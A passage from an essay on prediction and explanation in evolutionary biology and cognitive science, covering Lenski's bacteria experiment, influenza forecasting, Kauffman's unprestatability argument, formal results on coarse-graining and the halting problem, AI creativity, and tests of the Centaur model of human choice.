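| History | An unknown past state | What fossils lie in rocks of a certain age |
| Repeatability | Similar outcomes under similar conditions | Separate populations evolving the same trait |
| Fate | An outcome that is close to inevitable | A tiny isolated population dying out in the end |

A prediction in Hendry's sense can be about the past or present, as long as the predictor does not already know the answer. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar that kept its nectar at the bottom of a very long tube, and concluded that the island must have moths with tongues 10 to 11 inches long. His prediction was about moths alive at the time, though naturalists did not describe one until 1903.

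Only what Hendry calls prophecy is the kind of forecast that matters to Scriven's argument. Repeatability is closer to a conditional prediction of what will happen whenever certain conditions recur. A biologist may be able to predict what bacteria will do in a flask but not what they will do in the wild, where the conditions keep changing.

### Twelve populations in identical flasks

The longest test of repeatability began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor. Every day, his laboratory moves a sample of each population into a fresh flask containing glucose. The bacteria use up the glucose within about seven generations and then stop growing until the next transfer. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze some of each population so that they can later revive the bacteria and let them compete against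 their ancestor. Relative fitness is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the ancestor's during this competition, and it starts at 1.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared two curves for how fitness rises with the number of generations, t:

$$w=1+\frac{ct}{t+d}\qquad\text{and}\qquad w=(1+bt)^a$$

The first, a hyperbola, levels off and never passes 1 + c, while the second, a power law, keeps rising without limit but ever more slowly. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, roughly the values for these bacteria, the power law gives a fitness of 1.59 after 20,000 generations and 1.74 after 50,000. It would not reach 2 until about 200,000. The researchers fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations and extended them to 50,000. The hyperbola's predictions were too low, while the power law's closely matched the later measurements.

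The researchers already had the later measurements, so this was not a forecast, but they did not use those measurements to set the curve. Leconte reports the philosopher John Worrall's argument that a theory should get credit for fitting a known fact as long as nobody used that fact to build the theory. When Lenski's group measured fitness again at 60,000 generations, the power law still fit the data.

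The curve doesn't predict which mutations will occur or in which flask. Mary Williams, a philosopher who defended prediction in biology in the 1970s, compared evolutionary theory to the physics of gases, where the gas as a whole behaves regularly although a single molecule does not. The fitness curve matches her description well.

One population then changed in a way that nobody could have predicted from a curve. The liquid in the flasks had always contained citrate, a possible food, but *E. coli* normally cannot take it up when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used it. By generation 31,500, a few bacteria in one population could, and their descendants later multiplied until the flask turned noticeably cloudier. The other eleven populations had not evolved this ability by generation 60,000.

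The change might have come from a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time in any flask. Or an ordinary mutation might have been enough, but only in bacteria that already carried certain earlier ones. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski saw that these explanations predict different results if evolution is rerun from different points in the experiment. Bacteria from every period should be equally likely to produce citrate users if one rare mutation was responsible, but later bacteria should produce them more often if earlier mutations were needed.

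They revived frozen bacteria from many points in the population's past. In 2008 they reported no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells from the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later generations produced citrate users repeatedly, though still rarely, which suggests that a preparatory mutation had arisen by about generation 20,000. In 2012 the group found that, at the final step, a stretch of DNA had been duplicated next to the original, which put the gene for a citrate transporter beside a switch that is on when oxygen is present.

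So the researchers explained a single event that nobody had forecast, and tested the explanation with conditional predictions about what revived bacteria would do. It is hard to see what a forecast of the original event would have added. (At least they could have listed it as a possibility, since the citrate was there from the start. Kauffman denies that biologists can generally do even this.)

The change is rarer under some conditions than others. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues kept *E. coli* for long periods with citrate as almost the only remaining food, and obtained citrate users 46 times, some within as few as 12 generations. In Lenski's flasks, a bacterium that could barely use citrate had only until the next morning to benefit from it. His explanation therefore holds for his flasks, and extending it to all *E. coli* would have required varying the feeding schedule.

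### Does selection theory take risks?

Karl Popper and others complained that the theory of natural selection makes no surprising predictions that could turn out wrong. Winther (2009), in *Prediction in Selectionist Evolutionary Theory*, answers them partly with Lenski's experiment on twelve populations of bacteria. Populations with the same ancestor and the same conditions should change in parallel if natural selection is the main cause of evolutionary change, and drift apart if chance is. All twelve populations evolved larger cells and lost the ability to use most sugars other than glucose, including ribose. Winther argues that finding no parallel change at all would have falsified the theory.

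The parallel changes are good evidence for selection, but the loss of the ability to use ribose is weaker evidence than it looks. In 2001, Vaughn Cooper and colleagues found that losing the relevant genes gave the bacteria a small advantage, but also that mutation removed these genes unusually often. A trait lost that often will disappear from many populations with only a little help from selection. It also seems too strong to say that the theory would have failed without parallel change. When only one of the twelve populations began to eat citrate, biologists looked for an explanation in that population's past rather than doubting natural selection.

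Winther's other case concerns the origin of mitochondria, the parts of animal and plant cells that release energy from food. Lynn Margulis argued that they descend from free-living bacteria that had moved into other cells. On the rival view, they formed inside the cell when pieces of its own membranes pinched off. In 1975 Margulis listed 15 predictions. One was that mitochondrial DNA would turn out to resemble that of free-living bacteria, while the rival view implied that it should most resemble the DNA in the cell's own nucleus. Gene sequences later showed that she was right. (Another of the 15, that the whip-like tails of some cells also began as bacteria, was still undecided when Winther wrote.)

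The sequences could have refuted Margulis's account of where mitochondria came from, even though it concerned an event more than a billion years old. But both sides accepted natural selection, as Winther himself says, so the sequences did not test selection itself. "Evolutionary theory" may be too large to test all at once. Biologists test particular explanations that use it.

### Forecasting influenza

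Forecasting influenza's evolution comes closest to what Scriven thought impossible, predicting which organisms will have descendants. The virus changes fast enough to check a forecast within a year, and forecasts are needed to choose vaccine strains. Manufacturers take about six months to make a vaccine, so the World Health Organization has to choose strains in February for the next northern winter.

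In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model for H3N2, one of the two main types of influenza A that circulate each winter. The model gives each strain i a fitness $f_i$ based on its haemagglutinin, the surface protein that antibodies attack. A strain loses fitness if it resembles earlier strains to which many people are immune. It also loses fitness for mutations that probably harm the protein. Its share of infections next year then follows from its share this year:

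$$x_i(t+1)\propto x_i(t)\,e^{f_i}$$

If a strain causes 10% of infections and its fitness is one unit above that of all the others, its share grows to 0.1 × 2.72 ÷ (0.1 × 2.72 + 0.9), or about 23%. When tested on past seasons, the model usually predicted correctly whether the share of the larger groups of related strains would rise or fall.

Later work was less encouraging. In 2021 Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that H3N2 mutations that had been spreading quickly did not, on average, keep spreading, even though something had presumably favoured them. A mutation's chance of taking over was about equal to the share of viruses that already carried it. A mutation that helps the virus this year can lose its advantage as people become immune to it, or a fitter competitor can appear.

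In 2025 Wenxian Shi and colleagues at MIT published VaxSeer, which combines a language model trained on viral proteins with a model of how well a vaccine works against each strain. They tested it on ten past flu seasons. By their measure of how well a vaccine covers the viruses in circulation, its choice for the H3N2 subtype would have beaten the World Health Organization's in nine seasons. For the H1N1 subtype, it did at least as well in six.

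The following winter showed why forecasting with such models is hard. The organization chose its strains for 2025–26 in February 2025. Over the next months, a branch of H3N2 called subclade K spread with seven new changes in its haemagglutinin, and by December it made up most of the H3N2 in Europe and North America. The vaccine was a poor match for subclade K, but early British estimates suggested that vaccination still prevented about 70–75% of hospital attendances for flu among children and 30–40% among adults. Virologists could soon explain the spread, because some of the changes were at places where antibodies bind.

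In the equation, a strain that doesn't exist yet has a share of zero, and zero multiplied by any fitness is still zero. A model of this kind can therefore forecast how existing strains will compete, but it can't add new ones. Some theorists now try to guess the next mutations, but they have to guess the right combination and its timing. So Scriven and Mayr were too pessimistic about forecasting the next few months and probably about right for the longer term. Their pessimism had little to do with how well the theory explains, since the same account of immunity and competition supports the successful forecasts and explains the failed ones afterwards.

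### Explanations and stories

If an explanation doesn't need to forecast, it may seem that any story could count as one. Rudyard Kipling's *Just So Stories* give causes for the leopard's spots and the elephant's trunk. In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused fellow biologists of doing much the same, by inventing a use for every trait and treating the invention as an explanation.

Douglas thinks testable predictions separate science from just-so stories like Kipling's. Hempel's symmetry thesis required an explanation to be capable of predicting the very event it explains, and she considers this the reason the thesis failed. She asks only that an explanation lead to *further* predictions, which need not follow by deduction. A just-so story about how the elephant got its trunk either gives no idea what to expect of other animals or suggests something that quickly turns out false.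 Evolutionary theory, by contrast, implies that nobody will find human fossils alongside those of *Tyrannosaurus*, and how similar the genes of different species should be. Douglas offers these examples against Scriven, who had said that the business of evolutionary biology was explaining and not predicting.

She insists on this partly for psychological reasons. Once people know how something turned out, they easily come to feel that they understand why, even when they would never have thought of the story beforehand. That feeling doesn't indicate whether the story is true. Scientists may also adjust a theory, perhaps without noticing, until it fits awkward facts they already have, which they can't do with facts they don't yet know.

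A biologist can often test an evolutionary explanation by asking what else would have to be true if it were correct. For example, zebras may have stripes because stripes protect them from biting flies. In 2019 Tim Caro and colleagues tested whether stripes deter flies by putting striped coats on horses. Fewer horseflies landed on the striped coats than on plain ones, while the horses' uncovered heads attracted about as many as before. This doesn't prove that zebras evolved stripes because of flies, since a trait's current use may have nothing to do with its origin. Earlier work by the same group offers some evidence that they did, because the wild horses, asses and zebras with the most stripes tend to live where biting flies are common.

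In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, Cleland argues that hypotheses about the distant past succeed or fail mainly by how well they explain the evidence, rather than by what they predict. They often do this by tracing many separate facts to a common cause. In 1980, for example, Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth around the time the dinosaurs died out, because clay from that time contained far more iridium than expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites. Geologists later found mineral grains deformed by shock in the same layer, and around 1990 they identified a huge buried crater in Mexico.

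The hypothesis did not strictly imply that anyone would find a crater. If the asteroid had hit a part of the ocean floor that has since sunk into the Earth's mantle, the crater would be gone, and the hypothesis would have survived without it. Cleland has a point here, but the hypothesis made such traces much more likely than its rivals did, and geologists knew from it what to look for. Douglas would count that as prediction, since she requires only that the predictor not yet know the answer. She and Cleland seem to disagree more about the word "prediction" than about what the geologists should have done.

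Douglas's condition does need tightening, because it is easy to find some testable consequence of an explanation. Suppose someone said that the leopard got its spots from a painter who also liked to paint rocks near rivers. Anyone could check for spotted rocks near rivers, but finding them wouldn't support the story about the leopard. The observer who attributed the corridor robot's stops to colour also made many new predictions, and they all came true as long as she left the lamps alone. A useful test has to examine what would be different if the factor cited in the explanation were absent or changed. Blount and his colleagues could do this by reviving old bacteria, but for an asteroid, geologists have to work out the difference from physics and then look for traces.

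So an explanation must support conditional predictions about the factor it names, but it doesn't have to forecast the event. Paresis shows that it doesn't have to make the event probable either. Without conditional predictions, citing syphilis to explain paresis would be no different from citing an irrelevant fact about the patient. We have reason to believe an explanation only if someone can check at least one consequence that depends on the factor it names.

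That last condition is about when people are justified in accepting an explanation, and an explanation can be true without meeting it. A thousand years after the storm, there may be no evidence left of how Scriven's twin died. Lightning would still be the correct explanation, but nobody would have any reason to prefer it to a snakebite.

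## The swim bladder: can possible functions be listed in advance?

In February 2025 nobody knew that influenza subclade K would dominate the following winter. But a virologist could have written a rule that generates every haemagglutinin the virus might make. The protein is a chain of about 566 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so the possible chains of that length form a finite list, though one far too long to print. Stuart Kauffman holds that evolution also produces things nobody could have listed in advance.

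Kauffman's favourite example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish hover at one depth without swimming. In *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, a 2026 interview, he traces it to the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some of these lungs, and the ratio of air to water then let the fish detect neutral buoyancy, the point at which it neither sinks nor rises. (Most biologists would say that lungfish and fish with swim bladders share an ancestor that had lungs, but this doesn't affect the argument.) An organ for breathing had acquired a new use. Biologists call this a preadaptation, meaning that some effect of a body part makes no difference to survival until circumstances change and natural selection favours it.

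A gambler who throws a die doesn't know which face will come up, but she knows the six possibilities and can give each a probability. Kauffman calls the die unpredictable but evolution *unprestatable*, meaning that nobody can say what might happen, let alone how likely it is.

### The argument that no law entails evolution

Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, think no one could name all the preadaptations that might arise in humans alone over the next three million years. They conclude that no law of nature entails the course of evolution.

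They compare evolution with physics, where billiards is the standard example. A physicist first chooses the variables, the positions and momenta of the balls. These define the phase space, which is the set of all the states the balls could be in. She then writes down the equations of motion, the starting state and the boundary conditions (here, the edges of the table), and deduces the paths of the balls by solving the equations. Longo and colleagues argue that biologists can't do the same for evolution:

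1. To deduce how a system will change, a scientist must be able to state its phase space beforehand.
2. In evolution the relevant variables are functions, such as breathing or floating, because selection acts on what an organism's parts do for it.
3. The possible functions of a part are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them.
4. Biologists therefore can't state the phase space of evolution beforehand, and can't write equations of motion for it.
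5. They can't state the boundary conditions either. These are the organism's niche, and only selection reveals which features of the surroundings make up the niche.
6. So no law entails the evolution of life.

Longo and colleagues define a part's function as those of its effects that help keep the whole organism alive. A heart pumps blood and also makes sounds, but only the pumping is its function. They accept that physics can explain how an existing heart works, and that a doctor can name a bacterium as the cause of a patient's pneumonia. But when they describe long-term evolution, they replace causes with what they call enablement. For example, once fish had swim bladders, a worm could evolve to live only inside them. The swim bladder would make the worm's evolution possible without causing it, and nobody could have named this niche before swim bladders existed.

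The argument goes further than Scriven and Mayr's view that biologists can explain evolution without forecasting it. It also doesn't rest simply on the number of possibilities, since three perpendicular axes are enough to describe the infinitely many points of ordinary space. Longo and colleagues attribute this to symmetries, regularities that let a finite rule cover an infinite space, and they think evolution has no stable symmetries. Physicists can also handle a changing number of variables. When particles enter or leave a container of gas, the phase space gains or loses six dimensions for each one, but the physicist knows what kinds of particle can arrive and how probable each change is.

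A single line of text can specify every possible protein of 200 amino acids, although the universe will never have time to make each of them even once. *Biocosmology* (2022), which Kauffman co-wrote, accepts that quantum mechanics provides a complete space of states for all the biomolecules in an amoeba. The difficulty, on this view, is that nobody can state beforehand a set of variables that is useful for describing living things.

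### Screwdrivers and engine blocks

Most of the argument therefore depends on the third step. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, defends this step with the example of a screwdriver. Its owner can use it to drive in a screw, open a can of paint or wedge a door. The owner can also tie it to a stick to spear fish, and rent out the spear for 5% of the catch. The uses are indefinite in number and, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. Kauffman infers that no algorithm can list them.

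The lack of a natural order doesn't make a list impossible. Recipes have no natural order either, but a computer could print every possible string of letters, shortest first, and would eventually print every recipe that anyone could write in that alphabet. It would also print every finite description of a use for a screwdriver in that alphabet. Calling the uses "indefinite" doesn't support the inference either, because Kauffman, in his interview, defines the indefinite partly as what nobody can list, so the premise would already contain the conclusion.

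He could reply that most of the printout would be gibberish, with nothing to mark the real uses. Longo and colleagues add that a new function may need new words, whose meanings depend on circumstances that don't exist yet. These are fair points, but they change the claim. It is easy to list candidate descriptions but hard to pick out the ones that will turn out to describe something useful.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, extend the argument from body parts to the objects an organism handles. They use the psychologist James Gibson's word "affordance" for what the surroundings offer an organism, for good or ill. A step, for instance, affords climbing. An engine block can drive a car, serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack a coconut on a corner. Nobody can deduce one of these uses from another.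 Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works only by deduction from its ontology, meaning the objects, properties and rules its programmers gave it, explicitly or implicitly. It can recombine these like Lego bricks, but a child with adhesive tape and a cutter can join and reshape the bricks in ways the manufacturer's rules don't cover.

They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut and has only an engine block, which it uses as a paperweight. By moving about at random it may bump into the block and record that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to know that this discovery is useful and that "the block moved to the left" is not. If the solution takes several steps, nothing tells the robot after each one that it is getting closer. They conclude that organisms can find new affordances and algorithms can't, and that no system equivalent to a universal Turing machine can have true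 general intelligence. (A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program.)

One use of an object doesn't follow from another. Someone who knows only that the block makes a good paperweight can infer that it is heavy, but not that it will crack a coconut. If they also knew its shape, hardness and exact weight, they could work out both uses. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program would find the coconut use if it had a list of the block's properties, a rule that hard corners break breakable things, and the fact that coconuts are breakable. So it matters whether anyone could, in principle, list all the relevant properties in advance.

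### Four states and their descriptions

Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, assumes that every detailed physical state of a system is known and that no new ones can appear. He then asks whether the variables that describe the system on a larger scale could still be impossible to state in advance.

He treats a larger-scale description as a coarse-graining, which sorts the detailed states into groups, called a partition in mathematics, and ignores the differences within each group. Temperature is a coarse-graining of a gas because an enormous number of different arrangements of molecules have the same temperature. His example has four states, the pairs of binary digits 00, 01, 10 and 11.

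| What the description records | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| Nothing | {00, 01, 10, 11} |
| The first digit | {00, 01} and {10, 11} |
| The second digit | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |
| Both digits | {00}, {01}, {10} and {11} |

Four states have fifteen partitions. Another of them groups 00 with 11 and 01 with 10, so it records only whether the digits match. Somebody who knows only the first digit can't tell whether they match, just as somebody who knows only about the use as a paperweight can't work out the use with coconuts. But the full state determines whether the digits match.

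Palessandro distinguishes having the words for every description from knowing which of those words will be used. A *vocabulary* is a series of basic distinctions, such as "what is the first digit?", that some rule can generate one after another. It is complete for a purpose if every description needed for that purpose can be built from finitely many of its entries. A system with a complete vocabulary is formally prestatable. It is also dynamically prestatable if a procedure can determine, for any entry and in a finite time, whether that entry will ever become relevant.

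A distinction is relevant if it is necessary for a forecast, so relevance depends on what one chooses to predict and how far ahead. For fish, one might choose the number of descendants. A biologist can leave out the ratio of air to water in the lung as long as it makes no difference to that number, but she has to include it once it helps some fish to survive.

If the system is finite and deterministic, and someone has its complete rules, neither kind of prestatability can fail. A finite number of states has a finite number of partitions, so the vocabulary can include them all. The system must also eventually return to an earlier state, and because it is deterministic, it repeats itself from then on. Someone with the rules can follow it until the first repeat, note which distinctions became relevant along the way, and know that no others will. The observer of the sealed machine couldn't do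 this, because by Moore's theorem she could never be sure that she had the whole table.

### More descriptions than any vocabulary can express

With infinitely many states, no vocabulary is complete for every possible partition. Palessandro takes the states to be all infinite sequences of binary digits. A vocabulary has at most $\aleph_0$ entries, where $\aleph_0$ is the number of whole numbers, and combining finitely many entries at a time gives at most $\aleph_0$ descriptions. There are $2^{\aleph_0}$ sequences and $2^{2^{\aleph_0}}$ ways to partition them, far more than there are descriptions.

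One can also construct a missing partition directly. Suppose that Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on are all the descriptions that some vocabulary can express. Pick one state, r, and an endless series of others, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. The new partition has two groups. It puts s₁ with r if Q₁ separates them, and separates them if Q₁ puts them together. It treats s₂ the same way using Q₂, and so on through the series. Any states left over join r. The new partition differs from every Q on at least one pair of states, so the vocabulary can't express it. If it is added to the vocabulary, the same procedure produces another missing partition.

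Palessandro warns against reading this as a proof of Kauffman's claim. Almost all of these partitions have no apparent physical meaning, and nothing suggests that the one just constructed corresponds to anything a fish could sense or benefit from. A scientific problem may need only a small selection of partitions, and that selection may have a complete vocabulary even though the whole collection has none. To show that evolution is formally unprestatable, one would have to consider *biological functions* specifically and show that no vocabulary can describe them all.

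### Relevance and the halting problem

Palessandro's stronger result concerns a system that does have a complete vocabulary. It uses the halting problem, which is to find one procedure that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists. For example, a program that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number whose square is 49 stops at 7, but one that looks for a whole number whose square is 50 never stops.

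If such a procedure existed, we could number all the programs and write a new one that takes a number n and uses the procedure to check whether program n stops when its input is n. If the answer is yes, the new program loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. The new program has a number too. When its input is its own number, it loops forever if the procedure's answer is that it stops, and it stops if the answer is that it doesn't. The procedure is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

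In Palessandro's system, the state is an endless row of binary digits, g₀, g₁, g₂, …, together with a selector. Only g₀ is visible, and the task is to predict it. At each step the selector either copies one hidden digit into g₀, or picks none and sets g₀ to zero. The hidden digits never change. If the selector is about to pick digit 2, then 5, then 2 again, forecasting the next three steps requires only g₀, g₂ and g₅. The questions "what is digit 0?", "what is digit 1?" and so on therefore form a complete vocabulary, although the system has infinitely many states.

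Whether anyone can tell which digits will matter depends on the selector. One version picks digits 1, 2, 3 and so on in order. The relevant variables change forever, but the whole pattern is known, since every digit will matter once its turn comes. Another version of the selector runs every program on its own number. It does one step of one program, then one step of another, and keeps coming back to each so that none is left out. When it finds that program n has stopped, it picks digit n. Then

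$$\text{digit } n \text{ becomes relevant at some time}\iff\text{program } n \text{ stops when given } n$$

A procedure that could determine for every digit whether it will ever become relevant would solve the halting problem, so no such procedure exists. Anyone who watches for long enough will see a digit become relevant if it ever does, but there is no general way to find out that a digit never will.

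### What this does for Kauffman's claim

Palessandro's result removes one objection to Kauffman. The selector shows that all the physical states and laws can be fixed without all future variables being available in advance.

But the same example undermines the inference from "nobody can state the future variables" to "no law entails what happens". A law entails everything that happens in Palessandro's system, since anyone with the rules and the starting state can compute the state at any chosen time. Yet no general procedure can determine which digits will ever matter. Longo and colleagues could answer that they meant laws written in terms of biological functions. But they also conclude that no theory could entail everything that happens in the universe, and they need another reason for that conclusion.

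They do appeal to quantum chance, since a single quantum event can cause a mutation. This chance would mean that no law entails the particular outcome. But Kauffman agreed in 2013 that quantum mechanics still entails the set of *possible* outcomes, so quantum chance makes evolution unpredictable but not unprestatable.

The selector also falls short of Kauffman's claim about evolution, because its vocabulary is complete. In his terms, somebody could list everything that can happen but couldn't say which of those things will. The selector also needs unlimited memory, which no living thing has. By the usual physical estimates, a finite region with limited energy has a finite number of distinguishable states. If the Earth's biosphere is such a region and chance plays no part, Palessandro's finite result applies to it, and a long enough search would settle everything.

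No one could carry out that search. A row of 300 binary digits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, and the observable universe contains around 10⁸⁰ atoms. Palessandro accepts that a finite system can be unprestatable in practice, when the search needs more time, memory or energy than anyone could have. On that basis, the answer to Kauffman's question about the next three million years is surely no. But this is a weaker claim, because size alone doesn't make a system intractable. The selector that picks digits in order is infinite, yet its behaviour is easy to predict. Anyone who claims that a particular function was unprestatable in practice therefore has to argue that no shortcut was available.

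The swim bladder may not be the best example of something that couldn't be listed in advance. A zoologist who had seen only lungs, and who knew that air is lighter than water, might well have listed "could help the animal float". The worm that lives only in swim bladders seems more convincing, because she would have had to think of the swim bladder before she could think of the worm.

### Organisms, robots and language models

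Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, maintain that the biosphere and human art are both unpredictable and unprestatable, meaning that their possibilities can't be listed in advance. They consider present AI systems unpredictable to some extent, but not unprestatable.

We can prestate what a language model could write. If the model chooses from 100,000 pieces of text and an answer has 1,000 pieces, the possible answers are all the sequences of 1,000 pieces, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ in total. The same list includes everything a novelist could write at that length with those pieces. If the novelist is unprestatable because nobody can list the *meanings* or effects of what she might write, then the model is unprestatable for the same reason, since nobody has that list for the model either. *Biocosmology* grants that even an amoeba has a complete list of physical states. Organisms and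 machines both look prestatable when we list their states or symbols, but not obviously when we list uses.

Language models may not count as deterministic. Georgii, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, trace some of their variability to the way computers round numbers. In double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. When many processors share the work, the order of the operations can vary from run to run, and so can the result. Georgii and colleagues connect this to open-ended creativity. But it doesn't make a finite system unprestatable, because one could follow every path the system could take, rather than a single path until it repeats, and there would still be only finitely many states to visit.

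Roli and colleagues distinguish organisms from machines partly by how each responds to its surroundings. In their 2022 paper, they say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs. That is wrong for any machine with a memory, even a turnstile, which responds differently to the same push depending on whether someone has paid.

A robot acts in the same open world as an animal. *Emergence of Organisms*, an earlier paper by Roli and Kauffman, describes robots that sweep a room where bumps on the floor tend to be near the charging sockets. One robot runs into an obstacle, which leaves a dent in its aluminium body. The dent happens to fit the bumps and helps the robot reach the sockets faster. If the robots reproduced and passed on the dent, selection would spread it. The dent is effectively a preadaptation, and the designer didn't have to list its use in advance. The 2022 paper's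 objection is that a robot couldn't know which of its chance discoveries were useful. But the lungfish didn't know that a lung could help it float, either. That use spread through selection, as the dent could among robots that reproduced.

The remaining difference is that an organism builds and maintains itself. According to Roli and colleagues, this gives it goals of its own, whereas an AI system's designers choose what it should achieve. They argue that this is true even of deep learning, which finds patterns its programmers never wrote down, because the designers still choose the data and the measure of success. The difference is real for many present systems, but it concerns where goals come from. A system whose designers chose its goals can still find a way to reach them that nobody listed in advance.

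Others reject a hard boundary between organisms and machines. Bongard and Levin (2022), a computer scientist and a biologist, propose that the choice of description should depend on the observer and on what the description is useful for. Antikythera's *Survival*, a chapter of the book *What Is Intelligence?*, argues that life is entirely computational. It says open-ended evolution requires a device, described by the mathematician John von Neumann, that builds things, including copies of itself, and is also a full Turing machine. Kauffman replies that a cell constructs itself without executing a description, and that DNA has its role only inside a cell that is already maintaining itself. Neither position shows whether somebody could list a cell's possible functions.

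### New possibilities in mathematics

Mathematics allows a sharper test, because Roli and colleagues took a definite position on it in 2022. They quoted Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem and compared doing mathematics to stumbling around dark rooms until he found the light switch. They wrote that the insight that leads from one room to the next is not algorithmic.

Since then, a program has found a method that mathematicians had missed for decades. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, in which language models propose changes to code, another program scores each result, and the best versions go on to further rounds. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method that could also be applied block by block to larger matrices dated from 1969 and needed 49. People chose the problem and how to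 score the results, but they didn't supply the method.

Whether this method was a new possibility depends on what "new possibility" means. A simple program could list every method of this kind, shortest first, check each one by algebra, and stop at the first that needs only 48 multiplications. In that sense, the method could always have been listed in advance. Until 2025, nobody knew whether the program would ever stop. We now know that it would, but not in any useful time, because an alphabet of 100 symbols gives 10²⁰⁰ texts of just 100 characters. AlphaEvolve evidently used a much better method than checking every candidate in order.

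Wiles and AlphaEvolve have both produced new possibilities if "new" means that nobody had thought of them and no blind search could have reached them, but neither has if a new possibility must be missing from every list. Mathematical discovery doesn't separate people from machines under either definition, and at least one such discovery required no insight beyond what an algorithm can manage.

Kauffman now makes a narrower claim, that AI can't invent or predict new phase spaces, with the new variables that the biosphere and the economy keep creating. Longo likewise describes a language model as a probability distribution over existing strings of characters, and holds that the correlations it generates are different in kind from the novelty that evolution and people produce. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that write their own new tools. In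 theory such tools could transform what the agent can do, but the paper suggests that they only fill gaps in what already exists, because a model of human language writes them. That inference seems hasty, since a model trained on existing text can still write sentences and proofs that nobody has written before. The paper also describes testing for creativity that transforms the space of possibilities as an open and perhaps unsolvable problem. Without such a test, it is hard to see how anyone could establish that people have this kind of creativity and machines don't.

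## Centaur: predicting human choices without explaining them

Biologists can explain much of evolution that they could not have forecast, whereas Centaur predicts people's choices in 160 experiments but, as its makers agree, does not yet provide a theory of the mind. It is therefore a good test of the half of the symmetry thesis that Hempel left open, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The spots that precede measles already count against this claim, but they predict only one thing. Centaur predicts much more, so one might expect it to capture something about how people choose.

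### The data, the training and the score

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. They first transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain English by hand. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Each transcript gives the instructions and then what one participant saw, chose and received on every trial, for example which of two slot machines she played and how many points she won.

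They kept Llama's parameters fixed and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the original total. Training adjusted the new parameters to raise the probability the model gave to people's actual choices. Only the choices counted towards the score, so Centaur learned to predict them and not the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

For each experiment, the researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants and tested it on the other 10%. The score for each choice is −ln p, where p is the probability Centaur gave to the option the participant chose, so lower is better. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 64% for the participant's choice.

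The main rivals were 14 models, most of them from cognitive science. One is the Rescorla-Wagner rule for learning from rewards. After each play, the value V that a person assigns to a slot machine moves part of the way towards the reward r:

$$V\leftarrow V+\alpha\,(r-V)$$

If V is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.5, a reward of 1 raises V to 0.75. A second formula turns the machines' values into the probability of playing each one. Such a model specifies what a person is assumed to keep track of and how it changes.

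Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data. One replaced the spaceship story in a familiar game with a story about magic carpets. Another used three slot machines, while the closest training experiments used two. A third tested logical reasoning, which the researchers had deliberately kept out of Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
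| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one of the familiar experiments. It also helped predict how long people took to respond, although it had learned only from text. When there were three slot machines, the cognitive model was hardly better than guessing, which scores 1.10.

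The comparison was somewhat unfair to the cognitive models. Psychologists usually fit such a model to each person separately because people learn at different speeds, but here each model had one set of parameters for everybody. Centaur could adjust to each participant because the transcript included that person's earlier choices. Some of its lead may therefore come from inferring what kind of participant it was predicting.

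### How much earlier choices give away

In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) traced much of Centaur's advantage to patterns in each person's sequence of choices. When they removed the task from the transcript, Centaur still beat the cognitive models. When they removed the earlier choices instead, it did worse than those models on some tasks.

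In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested Centaur further on the four tasks where it had done best. In one of these, people learn which trees grow well in which garden, and press I to plant a tree or J to reject it. Liu and Ding made three altered versions of each transcript. The first had no instructions. The second had a false instruction to answer J every time, whatever the rest of the text contained. The third had only the choices, a string of Is and Js.

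Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when given no instructions or the false instruction. When given only the string of choices, it beat them on two. It did best with the intact transcripts, so it makes some use of the text. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

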